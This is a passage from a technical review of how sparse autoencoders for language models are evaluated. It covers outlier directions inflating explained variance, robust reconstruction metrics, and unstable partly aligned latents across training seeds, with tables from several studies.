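| Pythia-160M | 0.159 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.176 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.238 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

Across models, neither explained variance nor content FVU predicts splice cost (rank correlations of −0.08 and 0.15). Content FVU excludes PC1, but it still doesn't measure damage because models also differ in how sensitive they are to errors in the remaining directions. Content FVU and splice cost agree better within a single model. For example, training the SAE on activations without PC1 lowered both in all nine models.

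### A pilot study on Pythia

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, argues that explained variance can improve with model size while the model's predictions get worse. It covers 36 TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, at three depths and with 8 to 256 active latents, each trained on 10 million tokens. With 8 active latents at a middle layer, R² (explained variance, computed as in FVU_A) was 0.807 in the smaller model and 0.961 in the larger one, while the log's score for how well the loss is preserved fell from 0.340 to 0.235. The larger model had the higher R² and the lower loss score at all six sparsity levels.

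R² rose because the variance was 18 times larger in Pythia-410M than in Pythia-70M, while squared error per token was only 3.7 times larger. The effective number of dimensions (the participation ratio) logged for these layers was 4.0 in Pythia-70M and 1.2 in Pythia-410M. These values imply that PC1 held between 25% and 50% of the variance in Pythia-70M and between 85% and 92% in Pythia-410M.

The evidence that predictions got worse is weaker. The log covers only one training run per condition, and the 95% intervals for the two scores overlap widely (0.169 to 0.469 and 0.050 to 0.382). In a second set of runs that added Pythia-160M, the intervals overlapped for every pair of models, and the steady decline with model size disappeared at 32 or more active latents.

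The score itself is also unusual:

$$\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{rec}} = 2 - \frac{H^*}{H_{\mathrm{orig}}}$$

The score divides the splice cost by the model's own loss, so the same cost in nats gives a lower score in a model with a lower loss. The log includes this caveat, which could account for the whole result. The splice cost was 66% of the original loss in Pythia-70M and 76.5% in Pythia-410M. If Pythia-70M's original loss was more than 16% higher than Pythia-410M's, its splice cost in nats was also higher. On Delisle and Tan's text, Pythia-70M's loss was 15% higher than Pythia-160M's and 42% higher than Pythia-1.4B's. Pythia-410M is between Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B in size, so it probably had a lower splice cost in nats than Pythia-70M.

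With 32 active latents, longer training reversed the order of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M on the log's score. They scored 0.731 and 0.714 after 10 million training tokens, and 0.898 and 0.920 after 100 million. At 8 active latents, where the original gap was largest, the log has a longer run only for Pythia-70M. With 50 million tokens, its score rose from 0.340 to 0.670, while R² rose only from 0.807 to 0.863. The pilot therefore supports the claim that PC1 inflates R² in larger models, but not the claim that SAEs do more damage in them.

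### SAE errors and random errors

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions changes its predictions much more than random changes of the same length do, and he called the errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) confirmed the result in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* but questioned the comparison, because Gurnee's random directions were equally likely to point anywhere in the 768-dimensional space, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

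They therefore drew pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and changed activations in the direction of the difference between each pair. The resulting KL divergence was generally close to that of SAE errors, especially at layer 6, though the match varied between layers. Differences between pairs of real activations gave similar results. SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful in these comparisons, but the comparisons may themselves depend on outliers. If the covariance included first tokens, PC1 would account for most of the variance in GPT-2's middle layers, and most of the random directions would lie close to PC1.

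SAE errors are also systematic. Delisle and Tan cite work by Engels and colleagues showing that a linear function of the input can predict much of the error. Repeatedly missing the same structure may well do more harm than adding random noise, which mostly falls in directions the model ignores.

### Blind spots

The loss increase from splicing in the autoencoder's reconstructions is an average over tokens. An increase of 0.11 nats could mean that the loss rises by 0.11 at every token, or that it rises by 11 at one token in a hundred and stays the same at the rest. Improvements at some tokens can also cancel damage at others. KL divergence is never negative at any position, so it avoids this cancellation, but its average can still hide rare failures. Reporting the loss increase separately for different kinds of text, or reporting its highest percentiles across tokens, would reveal these failures.

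Downstream loss also barely changes when a reconstructed vector has the wrong length. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) uses this insensitivity to argue for encoders that depend only on an activation's direction. Length errors still matter to someone interpreting how strongly the latents activate.

The most important limitation is that a small increase in loss when the reconstruction is spliced in doesn't show that the latents mean anything. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely large dictionary with one latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent per token and explain nothing. They regard a good balance of sparsity and fidelity as "necessary but not sufficient".

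Experiments with real SAEs support this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting points during training. In loss and KL divergence, these SAEs closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes did better. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) examines end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. It reports that their cross-entropy scores were similar to those of other SAEs, but that they did notably worse on several tests of whether latents separate distinct concepts.

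Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens brought loss recovered close to the reference, but only 2% of the latents had a close match in the reference dictionary. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Part of this contrast may come from the scale of loss recovered, since doubling the loss added by splicing in the SAE, from 0.11 to 0.22 nats, lowers loss recovered by only about 0.01 in this model.

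## Reconstruction measures that resist outliers

Splice cost measures the damage to a model's predictions, but it doesn't show how much of an activation an SAE has preserved. Measuring that requires a reconstruction score that a few outlier tokens can't dominate. Statisticians have long used such scores, and SAE researchers have proposed others. All of these scores give less weight to some of the data, which can hide real failures.

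### Influence and breakdown point

The influence of an observation is how much a statistic changes when that observation changes. If one of N values changes by Δ, their mean changes by Δ/N, which has no upper limit because Δ has none. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of observations that can make a statistic arbitrarily large if their values are changed. For a mean, one observation is enough, so this fraction is 1/N, which approaches zero as N grows. For a median, it is about one half.

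MSE is a mean, so its breakdown point is also zero, and squaring the errors gives large ones even more weight. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out that a single large error can therefore dominate a least-squares fit. In the worked example, omitting the outlier's displacement raises the MSE from 30 to 10,006, while the median squared error stays at 30.

Outliers can distort FVU in either direction. A large error at one token can raise it without limit, and a long vector that the SAE reconstructs well can push it towards zero by inflating the variance in the denominator. Making only the numerator robust doesn't prevent the second distortion. In the example, the median error of 30 divided by the total variance of 9,998 is still only 0.003.

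### Content FVU with more components removed

Content FVU leaves PC1 out of both the error and the variance. The same formula works for the first r principal components:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{(r)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P_r e\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P_r(x-\bar{x})\rVert^2}, \qquad P_r = I - V_r V_r^{\top}$$

The columns of V_r are the components to remove, and r = 1 gives content FVU.

Content FVU resists an outlier direction but not outlier tokens, because it still averages squared errors and so has a breakdown point of zero. Delisle and Tan measured it on their SAEs trained without long activations. On ordinary tokens, it was 0.23 in Pythia-1.4B, 0.20 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.34 in Qwen-2.5-7B. On all tokens, it was 1.9, 24 and 253, respectively. Based on the reported errors, outlier tokens also raise the content FVU of the standard SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, from about 0.25 to 0.33.

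Removing several principal components would help if different kinds of outlier, such as first tokens and punctuation, lay along different directions. There is little need for this in Pythia-160M, where PC1 holds 92.4% of the variance at layer 6 and the second component holds only 0.7%, about 9% of what remains.

A larger r also discards content. In GPT-2, the 64 components after PC1 hold about 46% of the content variance, and the model may rely on them. When Delisle and Tan removed the second component from GPT-2's middle layer, the prediction loss rose from 3.93 to 4.22, while removing random directions gave 3.94. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the second component lowered the loss from 2.76 to 2.67. An evaluator who removes more than PC1 should therefore report the error along each removed component separately.

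The same applies to PC1 when it carries information about the text, as it seems to in Qwen-2.5-7B. An SAE could lose all of that information without changing content FVU, so FVU along PC1 should be reported as well.

### Medians, trimmed means and Huber losses

A median version of FVU makes both parts of the ratio robust:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{med}} = \frac{\mathrm{median}_n\,\lVert e_n\rVert^2}{\mathrm{median}_n\,\lVert x_n - m\rVert^2}$$

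Here m is the median activation, taken coordinate by coordinate. The drawback of this robustness is that the measure allows any error on almost half the tokens. An SAE that reconstructed 51% of tokens perfectly and returned zeros for the rest would get a perfect score.

A trimmed mean wastes less data. It discards a fixed share of the largest values and averages the rest, and its breakdown point equals the share discarded. Delisle and Tan found that large-norm tokens made up less than 3% of the text, so trimming 5% would be enough. Discarding the tokens with the longest input vectors keeps scores comparable because it removes the same tokens for every SAE, whereas discarding those with the largest errors removes different tokens for each SAE and hides its worst failures.

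Trimming by error already has a recent use in dictionary learning for signals such as heart recordings. Yehya, Benbakoura and colleagues (2025), in *RoseCDL*, learn recurring patterns from long signals and leave out of the training loss any stretch with an unusually large reconstruction error. One of their cutoffs is

$$\beta = \mathrm{Med} + \frac{3.5\,\mathrm{MAD}}{0.6745}$$

where Med is the median error and MAD is the median absolute difference from it. With a median of 30 and an MAD of 5, the cutoff would be about 56, however large the extreme errors were.

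They also consider a cutoff at the mean plus two or three standard deviations, but extreme errors can raise this cutoff. If a share p of the tokens had the same huge error and the rest had almost none, the huge errors would lie √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean. If p were 10% or more, none of them would exceed a cutoff of three standard deviations. Outlier tokens in language models are usually rare enough for either rule to catch a large error.

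Yehya and colleagues' method is meant to keep artefacts and rare events out of the dictionary, which limits its use here. Massive activations are also rare, but some models can't work without them, and a trimmed training loss could stop an SAE from ever learning to reconstruct them.

The Huber loss keeps every observation but reduces the weight of large errors. *Topological Learning under Sparsity through Huberized Distance Functionals* (2026) gives the usual definition, with a threshold c:

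$$\rho_c(u) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}u^2 & |u| \le c \\ c|u| - \tfrac{1}{2}c^2 & |u| > c \end{cases}$$

The slope of this function never exceeds c, so a single extreme observation has limited influence on a fit. But when the average Huber loss is used as a score, its breakdown point is still zero, because the loss keeps growing with the error. In the worked example, with u as the length of the error vector and c = 10, a reconstruction that omits the displacement has a loss of 11,250 on the outlier and 15 on an ordinary token. The outlier's loss is therefore 750 times as large, compared with about 43,000 times under squared error.

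Researchers often train with outlier-resistant losses by repeatedly reweighting an ordinary loss. In *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Talak and Georgiou minimise a weighted version of the original loss and update the weights at each iteration. They tested the method on regression, classification and 3D scene reconstruction. Median, trimmed and Huber errors are standard in statistics, but they seem untested as evaluation scores for SAEs.

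### Relative error per token

Relative error divides the squared error at each token by the squared length of that token's vector, then averages the ratios:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{\lVert e_n\rVert^2}{\lVert x_n\rVert^2}$$

An outlier token counts no more than any other token with the same ratio. Each ratio's denominator is the token's squared distance from zero, whereas FVU_B uses the squared distance from the mean. Outliers therefore can't change the denominator by shifting the mean, but an SAE scores better for reconstructing any large constant that all tokens share.

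Both versions can fail when a denominator is small. Suppose there are no outliers and 127 of 128 tokens have a ratio of 0.30. The remaining token is at a squared distance of 1 from the mean and has a squared error of 30, so its ratio is 30. This raises the average from 0.30 to 0.53, while the median would stay at 0.30. Uncentred relative error has this problem only for vectors close to zero.

*ScopeSAE* uses relative squared error as its training loss. It first standardises the coordinates of each token's vector to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This gives all vectors nearly the same length, so the division in the relative error only rescales the loss. The protection against outliers therefore comes from the standardisation.

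Measuring reconstruction error on normalised activations can considerably change the size of an effect. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares SAEs for a standard model and an adversarially trained one. MSE on the original activations was 2.65% lower for the adversarially trained model (1.129 against 1.160). In normalised activation space, the error was 12% lower (0.0768 against 0.0877), though this figure comes from one SAE per model instead of three.

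### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors:

$$\cos(x,\hat{x}) = \frac{x\cdot\hat{x}}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert\hat{x}\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1, so one token can change the average over N tokens by at most 2/N. It does not depend on vector length, so an SAE that returned every vector at half its length would score 1.

Some evidence supports ignoring the length of activations. *Size Doesn't Matter* swapped either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths, measured by KL divergence. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because the activations of two random tokens usually have similar lengths but very different directions.

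The more serious weakness is that a few coordinates can determine a vector's direction. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this in four older transformers by sampling 500,000 token pairs from Wikipedia and splitting each pair's cosine similarity into contributions from each coordinate. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 contributed more than 99% of the average similarity.

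Timkey and van Schijndel then removed the coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity and checked how well the new similarities predicted the original ones. In the last layer of GPT-2, the new similarities explained 82% of the variation in the original ones after one coordinate was removed and 23% after three. In layer 11 of BERT, removing one coordinate reduced this to 5%. They also set coordinates to zero one at a time, measured the change in the model's predictions, and found that the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the model's behaviour.

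They compared different tokens with each other, but the arithmetic is the same when an SAE evaluation compares a token with its own reconstruction. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate were constant, a reconstruction that returned 180 there and zero everywhere else would have a cosine similarity of about 0.993 with the original.

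Their remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of word similarity. When the data include outlier tokens, the median is a safer centre than the mean. In the worked example, an ordinary token whose reconstruction misses 30% of the content has a cosine similarity of 0.84. The outlier has shifted the mean by 8.8 units, and subtracting that mean raises the similarity to 0.91 although the reconstruction is unchanged.

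Results for real SAEs suggest that relative error and cosine similarity avoid the inflation seen in explained variance but don't reliably track downstream loss. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* gives these scores for middle layers of three Pythia models. Relative error here is the average ratio of lengths, not squared lengths. The last column is the loss score used in that log, where 1 is perfect.

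| Model | Active latents | R² | Cosine similarity | Relative error | Loss score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 0.810 | 0.856 | 0.506 | 0.372 |
| Pythia-160M | 8 | 0.907 | 0.869 | 0.485 | 0.331 |
| Pythia-410M | 8 | 0.961 | 0.809 | 0.574 | 0.269 |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 0.891 | 0.920 | – | 0.729 |
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 0.938 | 0.932 | – | 0.696 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.974 | 0.919 | – | 0.723 |

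With 8 active latents, the largest model has the worst cosine similarity, relative error, and loss score, but the best R². With 32 active latents, Pythia-160M has the highest cosine similarity and the lowest loss score. These results are weak evidence about which measure is better because the loss score has weaknesses.

### FVU within bands of token length

An evaluator can also group tokens by the length of their activation vectors and compute FVU separately for each group. This keeps outliers in the evaluation without letting them affect the score for ordinary tokens.

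The result depends on where the bands begin and end. If the worked example were split into quarters, the top quarter would contain the outlier and 31 ordinary tokens. The outlier would make up a larger share of this band than of the whole text, and the band's variance would be about 38,800. An SAE that missed 30% of the content would have an explained variance of 99.9% in this band, higher than its overall score. A band boundary should therefore fall in the gap between ordinary and outlier tokens.

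In a band that contains only outliers, by contrast, FVU can be very high even when the error is small compared with the outliers' length. The outliers in the example have the same displacement in every text, so the variance within their band is just the content variance of 100. If the SAE makes the displacement 10% too small, the squared error is 12,799 and FVU is 128, because FVU measures the error relative to the differences between outliers, not to their length. *Size Doesn't Matter* reports an explained variance of −184 for the longest quarter of tokens in an SAE that scores 0.77 overall, and also attributes it to small variance within the band. For a narrow band, it helps to report relative error as well.

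### Error in whitened coordinates

Whitening rescales the principal components so that each has the same variance. If vᵢ is the i-th component, λᵢ its variance and ε a small constant, the whitened FVU is

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{white}} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{E}(v_i\cdot e)^2/(\lambda_i+\varepsilon)}{\sum_i \lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\varepsilon)}$$

When ε is zero, this is the average of the individual components' FVUs. It resembles the per-dimension formula but doesn't depend on how the outlier direction aligns with the coordinate axes.

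Weighting all directions equally also amplifies noise. Suppose the example has 100 more directions, each with a variance of 0.01, and the SAE misses all of them. Together they have 1% as much variance as the content. If the SAE reconstructs the displacement exactly and misses 30% of the rest of the content, content FVU is 0.31, but whitened FVU is 0.65.

A positive ε reduces the weight of the noise. Delisle and Tan set it to one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance when they whitened training data. In the example, this rule makes ε about 1 and brings the score back to 0.31, but ε now depends on the outliers. If the outlier were ten times farther away, ε would be a hundred times larger, and the same SAE would score about 0.15. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the rule makes ε about 320 times the average variance of the other 3,583 directions, so whitening would barely change the relative weights of most of them.

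SAE researchers have used whitening mainly in training. Delisle and Tan undid it before measuring reconstruction error, so its value as an evaluation measure remains largely untested.

### Error weighted by the loss gradient

Reconstruction error can also take its weights from the model. With the loss gradient g from the previous section, a natural choice is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(g\cdot e)^2$$

The square stops positive and negative effects from cancelling.

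This measure fails for large errors, such as the deletion of a massive activation, as does the linear approximation behind it. Normalisation keeps the gradient along a token's own vector close to zero, and at an outlier token that vector points almost exactly along the massive activation. The formula would therefore assign almost no penalty to deleting the massive activation, even in models where doing so ruins the predictions.

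*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* lists sensitivity-weighted errors as future work. *ScopeSAE* computes the gradient but uses it to choose which layer to take each token's activation from.

### The worked example under each measure

The table applies the main measures to the same five reconstructions as before. The content is spread evenly over 100 directions, the ordinary tokens lie at zero along PC1, and the Huber threshold is 10. Huber loss is divided by the loss from predicting zero for every token. For cosine similarity, the content error is at right angles to the reconstructed content, and an all-zero reconstruction counts as 0. Lower is better for every measure except cosine similarity.

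| Reconstruction | Content or median FVU | Relative error | Cosine similarity | Huber ratio | Whitened FVU (ε = 0) | FVU among outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement exact, 30% of content missing | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Displacement exact, all content missing | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Displacement 10% too small, 30% of content missing | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 128 |
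| Displacement missing, 30% of content missing | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 12,769 |
| Displacement missing, content exact | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 12,769 |

Content FVU, median FVU, relative error, cosine similarity and whitened FVU all measure the content well and barely change when the SAE loses the outlier. The Huber ratio changes with both kinds of loss, so its value alone doesn't show whether an SAE has lost content or the outlier. It is better for an SAE that captures no content (0.36) than for one that captures all of it but misses the outlier (0.64). Content FVU and the FVU among outliers together distinguish the two losses in all five cases.

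### A minimal report for a dictionary

Many papers, including Brzozowski and Chung's, report only explained variance and loss recovered. One of their main settings is layer 8 of Pythia-160M, where Delisle and Tan measured a PC1 share of 87% on Wikipedia text. At that share, content FVU would be about eight times total FVU. Brzozowski and Chung used different text, so their factor may be quite different, but readers could calculate it if the paper also reported the PC1 share.

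A more useful report would include:

- **Token rules:** the text source and passage length, the special tokens included, and any length cutoff. The PC1 share and the FVUs should use the same tokens.
- **PC1 share, total FVU and content FVU:** FVU along PC1 follows from these three, but it is better to print it, because rounding can hide a small value.
- **Quantiles of squared error per token:** the median, the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the maximum. In the worked example, outliers make up 0.8% of tokens, so even the 99th percentile would miss them.
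- **Splice cost in nats:** with the model's original loss beside it.

Delisle and Tan's measurements can fill in most of this for two dictionaries. The measurements for both use Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens, including special tokens but not padding. The table replaces quantiles with the average content error for ordinary tokens and for outlier tokens, each divided by the average content variance of all tokens.

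| Measure | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 share | 96.9% | 99.89% |
| Total FVU | 0.0044 | 0.00037 |
| Content FVU | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| FVU along PC1 | below 0.00002 | below 0.000002 |
| Outlier tokens | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Content error, ordinary tokens | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Content error, outlier tokens | 0.06 | 4.5 |
| Splice cost (nats) | 0.081 | 0.115 |
| Original loss (nats) | 3.96 | 2.51 |

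Content error in Qwen-2.5-7B is about 18 times higher on outlier tokens than on ordinary ones. In GPT-2, it is less than half as high on outlier tokens as on ordinary ones. Neither difference is visible in any of the FVUs.

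## Unstable and dense latents along the dominant direction

An SAE trained in the usual way reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, but its reconstruction score doesn't show how many latents it uses to do so, or whether any of them corresponds to a feature of the model. Delisle and Tan found that most of their SAEs spread PC1 over dozens of latents, and that each training run produced a different set. Other papers study dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens. Researchers disagree about whether dense latents are training flaws or real signals.

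### Many exact ways to rebuild one direction

Suppose an activation lies entirely along PC1, so that x = av₁ with a positive. One latent with direction v₁ and strength a reconstructs it exactly. Two latents that point only partly along v₁ can do the same if their other components cancel. Take any unit vector u at right angles to v₁ and any angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, and let

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v_1 + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v_1 - \sin\theta\, u$$

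Both directions have length one, and their sum is 2cos θ v₁. Giving each latent the strength a/(2cos θ) therefore yields

$$\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-) = a\,v_1$$

Every choice of u and θ works, so there are infinitely many exact solutions. Delisle and Tan prove this for TopK SAEs that allow at least two active latents. They also prove a version that uses four latents to handle negative values of a. They define a latent's PC1 alignment as the squared cosine between its direction and v₁, which is cos²θ here. Tiles are partly aligned latents that reconstruct PC1 together.

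If the alignment is 0.1, cos θ is about 0.316. To reconstruct a component of size 1, each of the two latents needs a strength of 1.58, so the total is 3.16, compared with 1 for a single aligned latent. TopK limits only the number of active latents. As long as the limit leaves room for both, the training loss is zero in either case and training has no reason to prefer one solution. An L1 penalty does distinguish them, because it grows with total strength. By the triangle inequality, whenever unit-length directions with non-negative strengths add up to x,

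$$\lVert x\rVert \le \sum_j z_j$$

and the two sides are equal only if every active latent points along x.

Two training runs can therefore produce latents that look unrelated. If the second run uses a vector u′ at right angles to both u and v₁, each latent from the first run has a cosine of only 0.1 with each latent from the second, even though both pairs reconstruct PC1 exactly.

Tiles also behave oddly when a researcher removes one to see what it does. With an alignment of 0.1, the squared errors are:

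| Latents removed | Error along PC1 | Error in other directions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One tile | 0.25a² | 2.25a² | 2.5a² |
| Both tiles | a² | 0 | a² |

Removing one tile increases the error more than removing both, because nothing cancels the remaining tile's component along u. The error from removing one grows without limit as θ approaches 90 degrees, so a latent that is nearly orthogonal to PC1 and almost unrelated to the text can look extremely important.

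### Latents that do not recur between training runs

Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each model with different random seeds and compared their dictionaries. They counted a latent as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some latent in the other SAE. They took this approach from Paulo and Belrose, who had found that only about 30% of latents recurred between runs on Llama-3-8B. They then ranked the latents by importance, measured as the rise in the model's prediction loss when a single latent was set to zero in the SAE's reconstruction.

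In GPT-2, only 5.5% of the 50 most important latents had a match across seeds, so about 47 did not recur. Among 50 latents chosen at random, about 27 would lack a match. One might expect the reverse, since the model and the data should determine the most important latents most strongly. The table gives cross-seed sharing in nine models, ordered from highest to lowest PC1 share.

| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50 after excluding PC1-aligned latents |
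|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 4.0% | 96.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0% | 13.0% | 87.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

For the last column, Delisle and Tan left the SAEs unchanged and dropped latents with a PC1 alignment of 0.01 or more from the ranking. (A random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions has an average alignment of 0.0013.) This removed between 0.7% and 3.9% of the latents in each dictionary, so these few latents account for the low figures.

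Tiles, the latents with intermediate alignment, almost never recur across runs, with sharing rates between 0% and 2.6%. Each model has 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the latents that fire regularly. Latents with lower alignment recur at the normal rate for their dictionary. A few latents have an alignment of at least 0.6 and recur in every run, and Delisle and Tan call these canonical. Of the ten dictionaries they examined, including one for Llama-3.1-70B, four have one canonical latent, Gemma-2-2B's has two and the other five have none.

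The failure is confined to the top of the ranking. In GPT-2, the sharing rate rises back to 45.8% for the top 150 latents and reaches 60.1% for the top 300. Over the whole dictionary, important latents are slightly more likely to recur, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19. But researchers use the top of the ranking to select latents for further study, for example to trace how a model computes an answer.

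A comparison across layers of Pythia-1.4B supports the link to PC1. The top-50 sharing rates were 14% and 8% at layers 3 and 12, where PC1 dominates, but 96% at the last layer, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance.

### Why tiles rank as important

The two-latent example predicts that removing a tile does harm mainly by upsetting the cancellation outside PC1. Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only part of each top-50 latent's contribution. In GPT-2, the separate effects of removing the 50 latents add up to 4.83 nats. Removing only their components outside PC1 gives 4.71 nats, and removing only their components along PC1 gives 0.06. Across nine models, the components outside PC1 reproduce between 71% and 107% of the full effect. (The parts need not add up to the whole, because loss does not respond linearly.)

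Removing many of these latents together can do less harm than their separate effects suggest, as in the example. When Delisle and Tan removed all 455 latents with above-average PC1 alignment from the GPT-2 SAE, the loss rose by 2.39 nats, half the total for the 50 separate removals. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, removing 141 such latents together raised the loss by 7.72 nats, mostly because the PC1 component was missing. PC1 matters to that model, even though none of these latents individually has a stable role in reconstructing it.

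Since the ranking reflects broken cancellation, it also depends on what replaces the removed latent. The next table compares setting the latent's strength to zero with two random replacements. The first uses the latent's strength on a random token, and that strength is usually zero. The second changes the latent only on tokens where it fires, and uses its strength on another such token. Delisle and Tan tested the random replacements on every latent in GPT-2, but on only a selection of latents in the other models shown.

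| Model | Top-50 sharing: zero | Strength from any token | Strength from a token where it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 4.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 8.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 0.0% | 52.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0% | 2.0% | 51.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 73.0% | 90.0% |

A tile with nearly the same strength at every outlier hardly changes under the last replacement, so the cancellation remains and the tile falls in the ranking. This probably explains the high rates in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, where nearly all outliers are first tokens. Outliers in Pythia-1.4B also occur at other positions, where tile strengths may vary more.

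Top-50 sharing also depends on which tokens the ranking loss includes. In a replication with ten GPT-2 SAEs, excluding the first position from that loss raised sharing from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. Most of the tiles' apparent importance in GPT-2 therefore comes from the first position in each text.

### Adding an L1 penalty

If tiles are unstable because TopK does not penalize total strength, penalizing it should make them stable. Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty with weight β to the TopK loss for GPT-2 and trained five SAEs at each of four values of β.

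| β | Top-50 sharing | L0 | Content FVU | Latents with alignment of 0.01 to 0.3 | Sharing among those latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 64.0 | 0.139 | 65 | 3% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 64.0 | 0.139 | 97 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 63.8 | 0.139 | 461 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 63.5 | 0.139 | 1,307 | 72% |

Sharing among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. This is good evidence that the original SAEs could have reached many solutions of about equal quality, and that which one they reached was arbitrary.

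With the penalty, the number of partly aligned latents rose twentyfold, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, whereas the simple example would suggest that one aligned latent replaces the tiles. They also became similar in directions other than PC1. After Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the matched directions, the average cosine between them rose from 0.165 without the penalty to 0.831 at the highest weight. This is probably because an SAE has to reconstruct other content along with PC1. The lowest-loss solution for the whole vector may then use many latents that point slightly towards PC1, and the penalty makes different runs learn roughly the same ones.

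Two further experiments show that tiles have some use. In one, Delisle and Tan started a single latent along PC1 and trained without a penalty. The median number of tiles in GPT-2 fell from 65 to one and top-50 sharing rose to 68%, but content FVU also rose, from 0.149 to 0.165. In the other, they made 40 attempts across eight models to retrain only the PC1-aligned latents from random starting points. None came within 1% of the error that the original latents reached with the same amount of extra training. The proof that infinitely many solutions are equally good applies to PC1 in isolation. In a trained dictionary, the tiles have adapted to the other latents, so an arbitrary new set does not fit as well.

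The right weight also depends on the training setup. For Pythia-1.4B, a weight of 0.01 gave a sharing rate of 16%, while 0.1 gave 94%. In the ten-seed GPT-2 experiment, which limited the size of each training update, a weight of 0.3 left almost every latent in the dictionary inactive. The median SAE had an L0 of 0.05 and captured none of the content.

### SAE types and the Gemma exceptions

Delisle and Tan also compared five types of SAE: the four described earlier and the Gated SAE, which uses one set of values to decide which latents fire and another to set their strengths. For this comparison, they ranked only the 1,500 latents with the largest average squared strength, so the TopK figures differ somewhat from those above. The table gives top-50 sharing in percent.

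| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 47.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10.0 | 18.0 | 26.0 | 15.0 | 97.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.0 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87.0 | 96.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 97.0 |
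| Gemma-2-9B | 90.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 95.0 |

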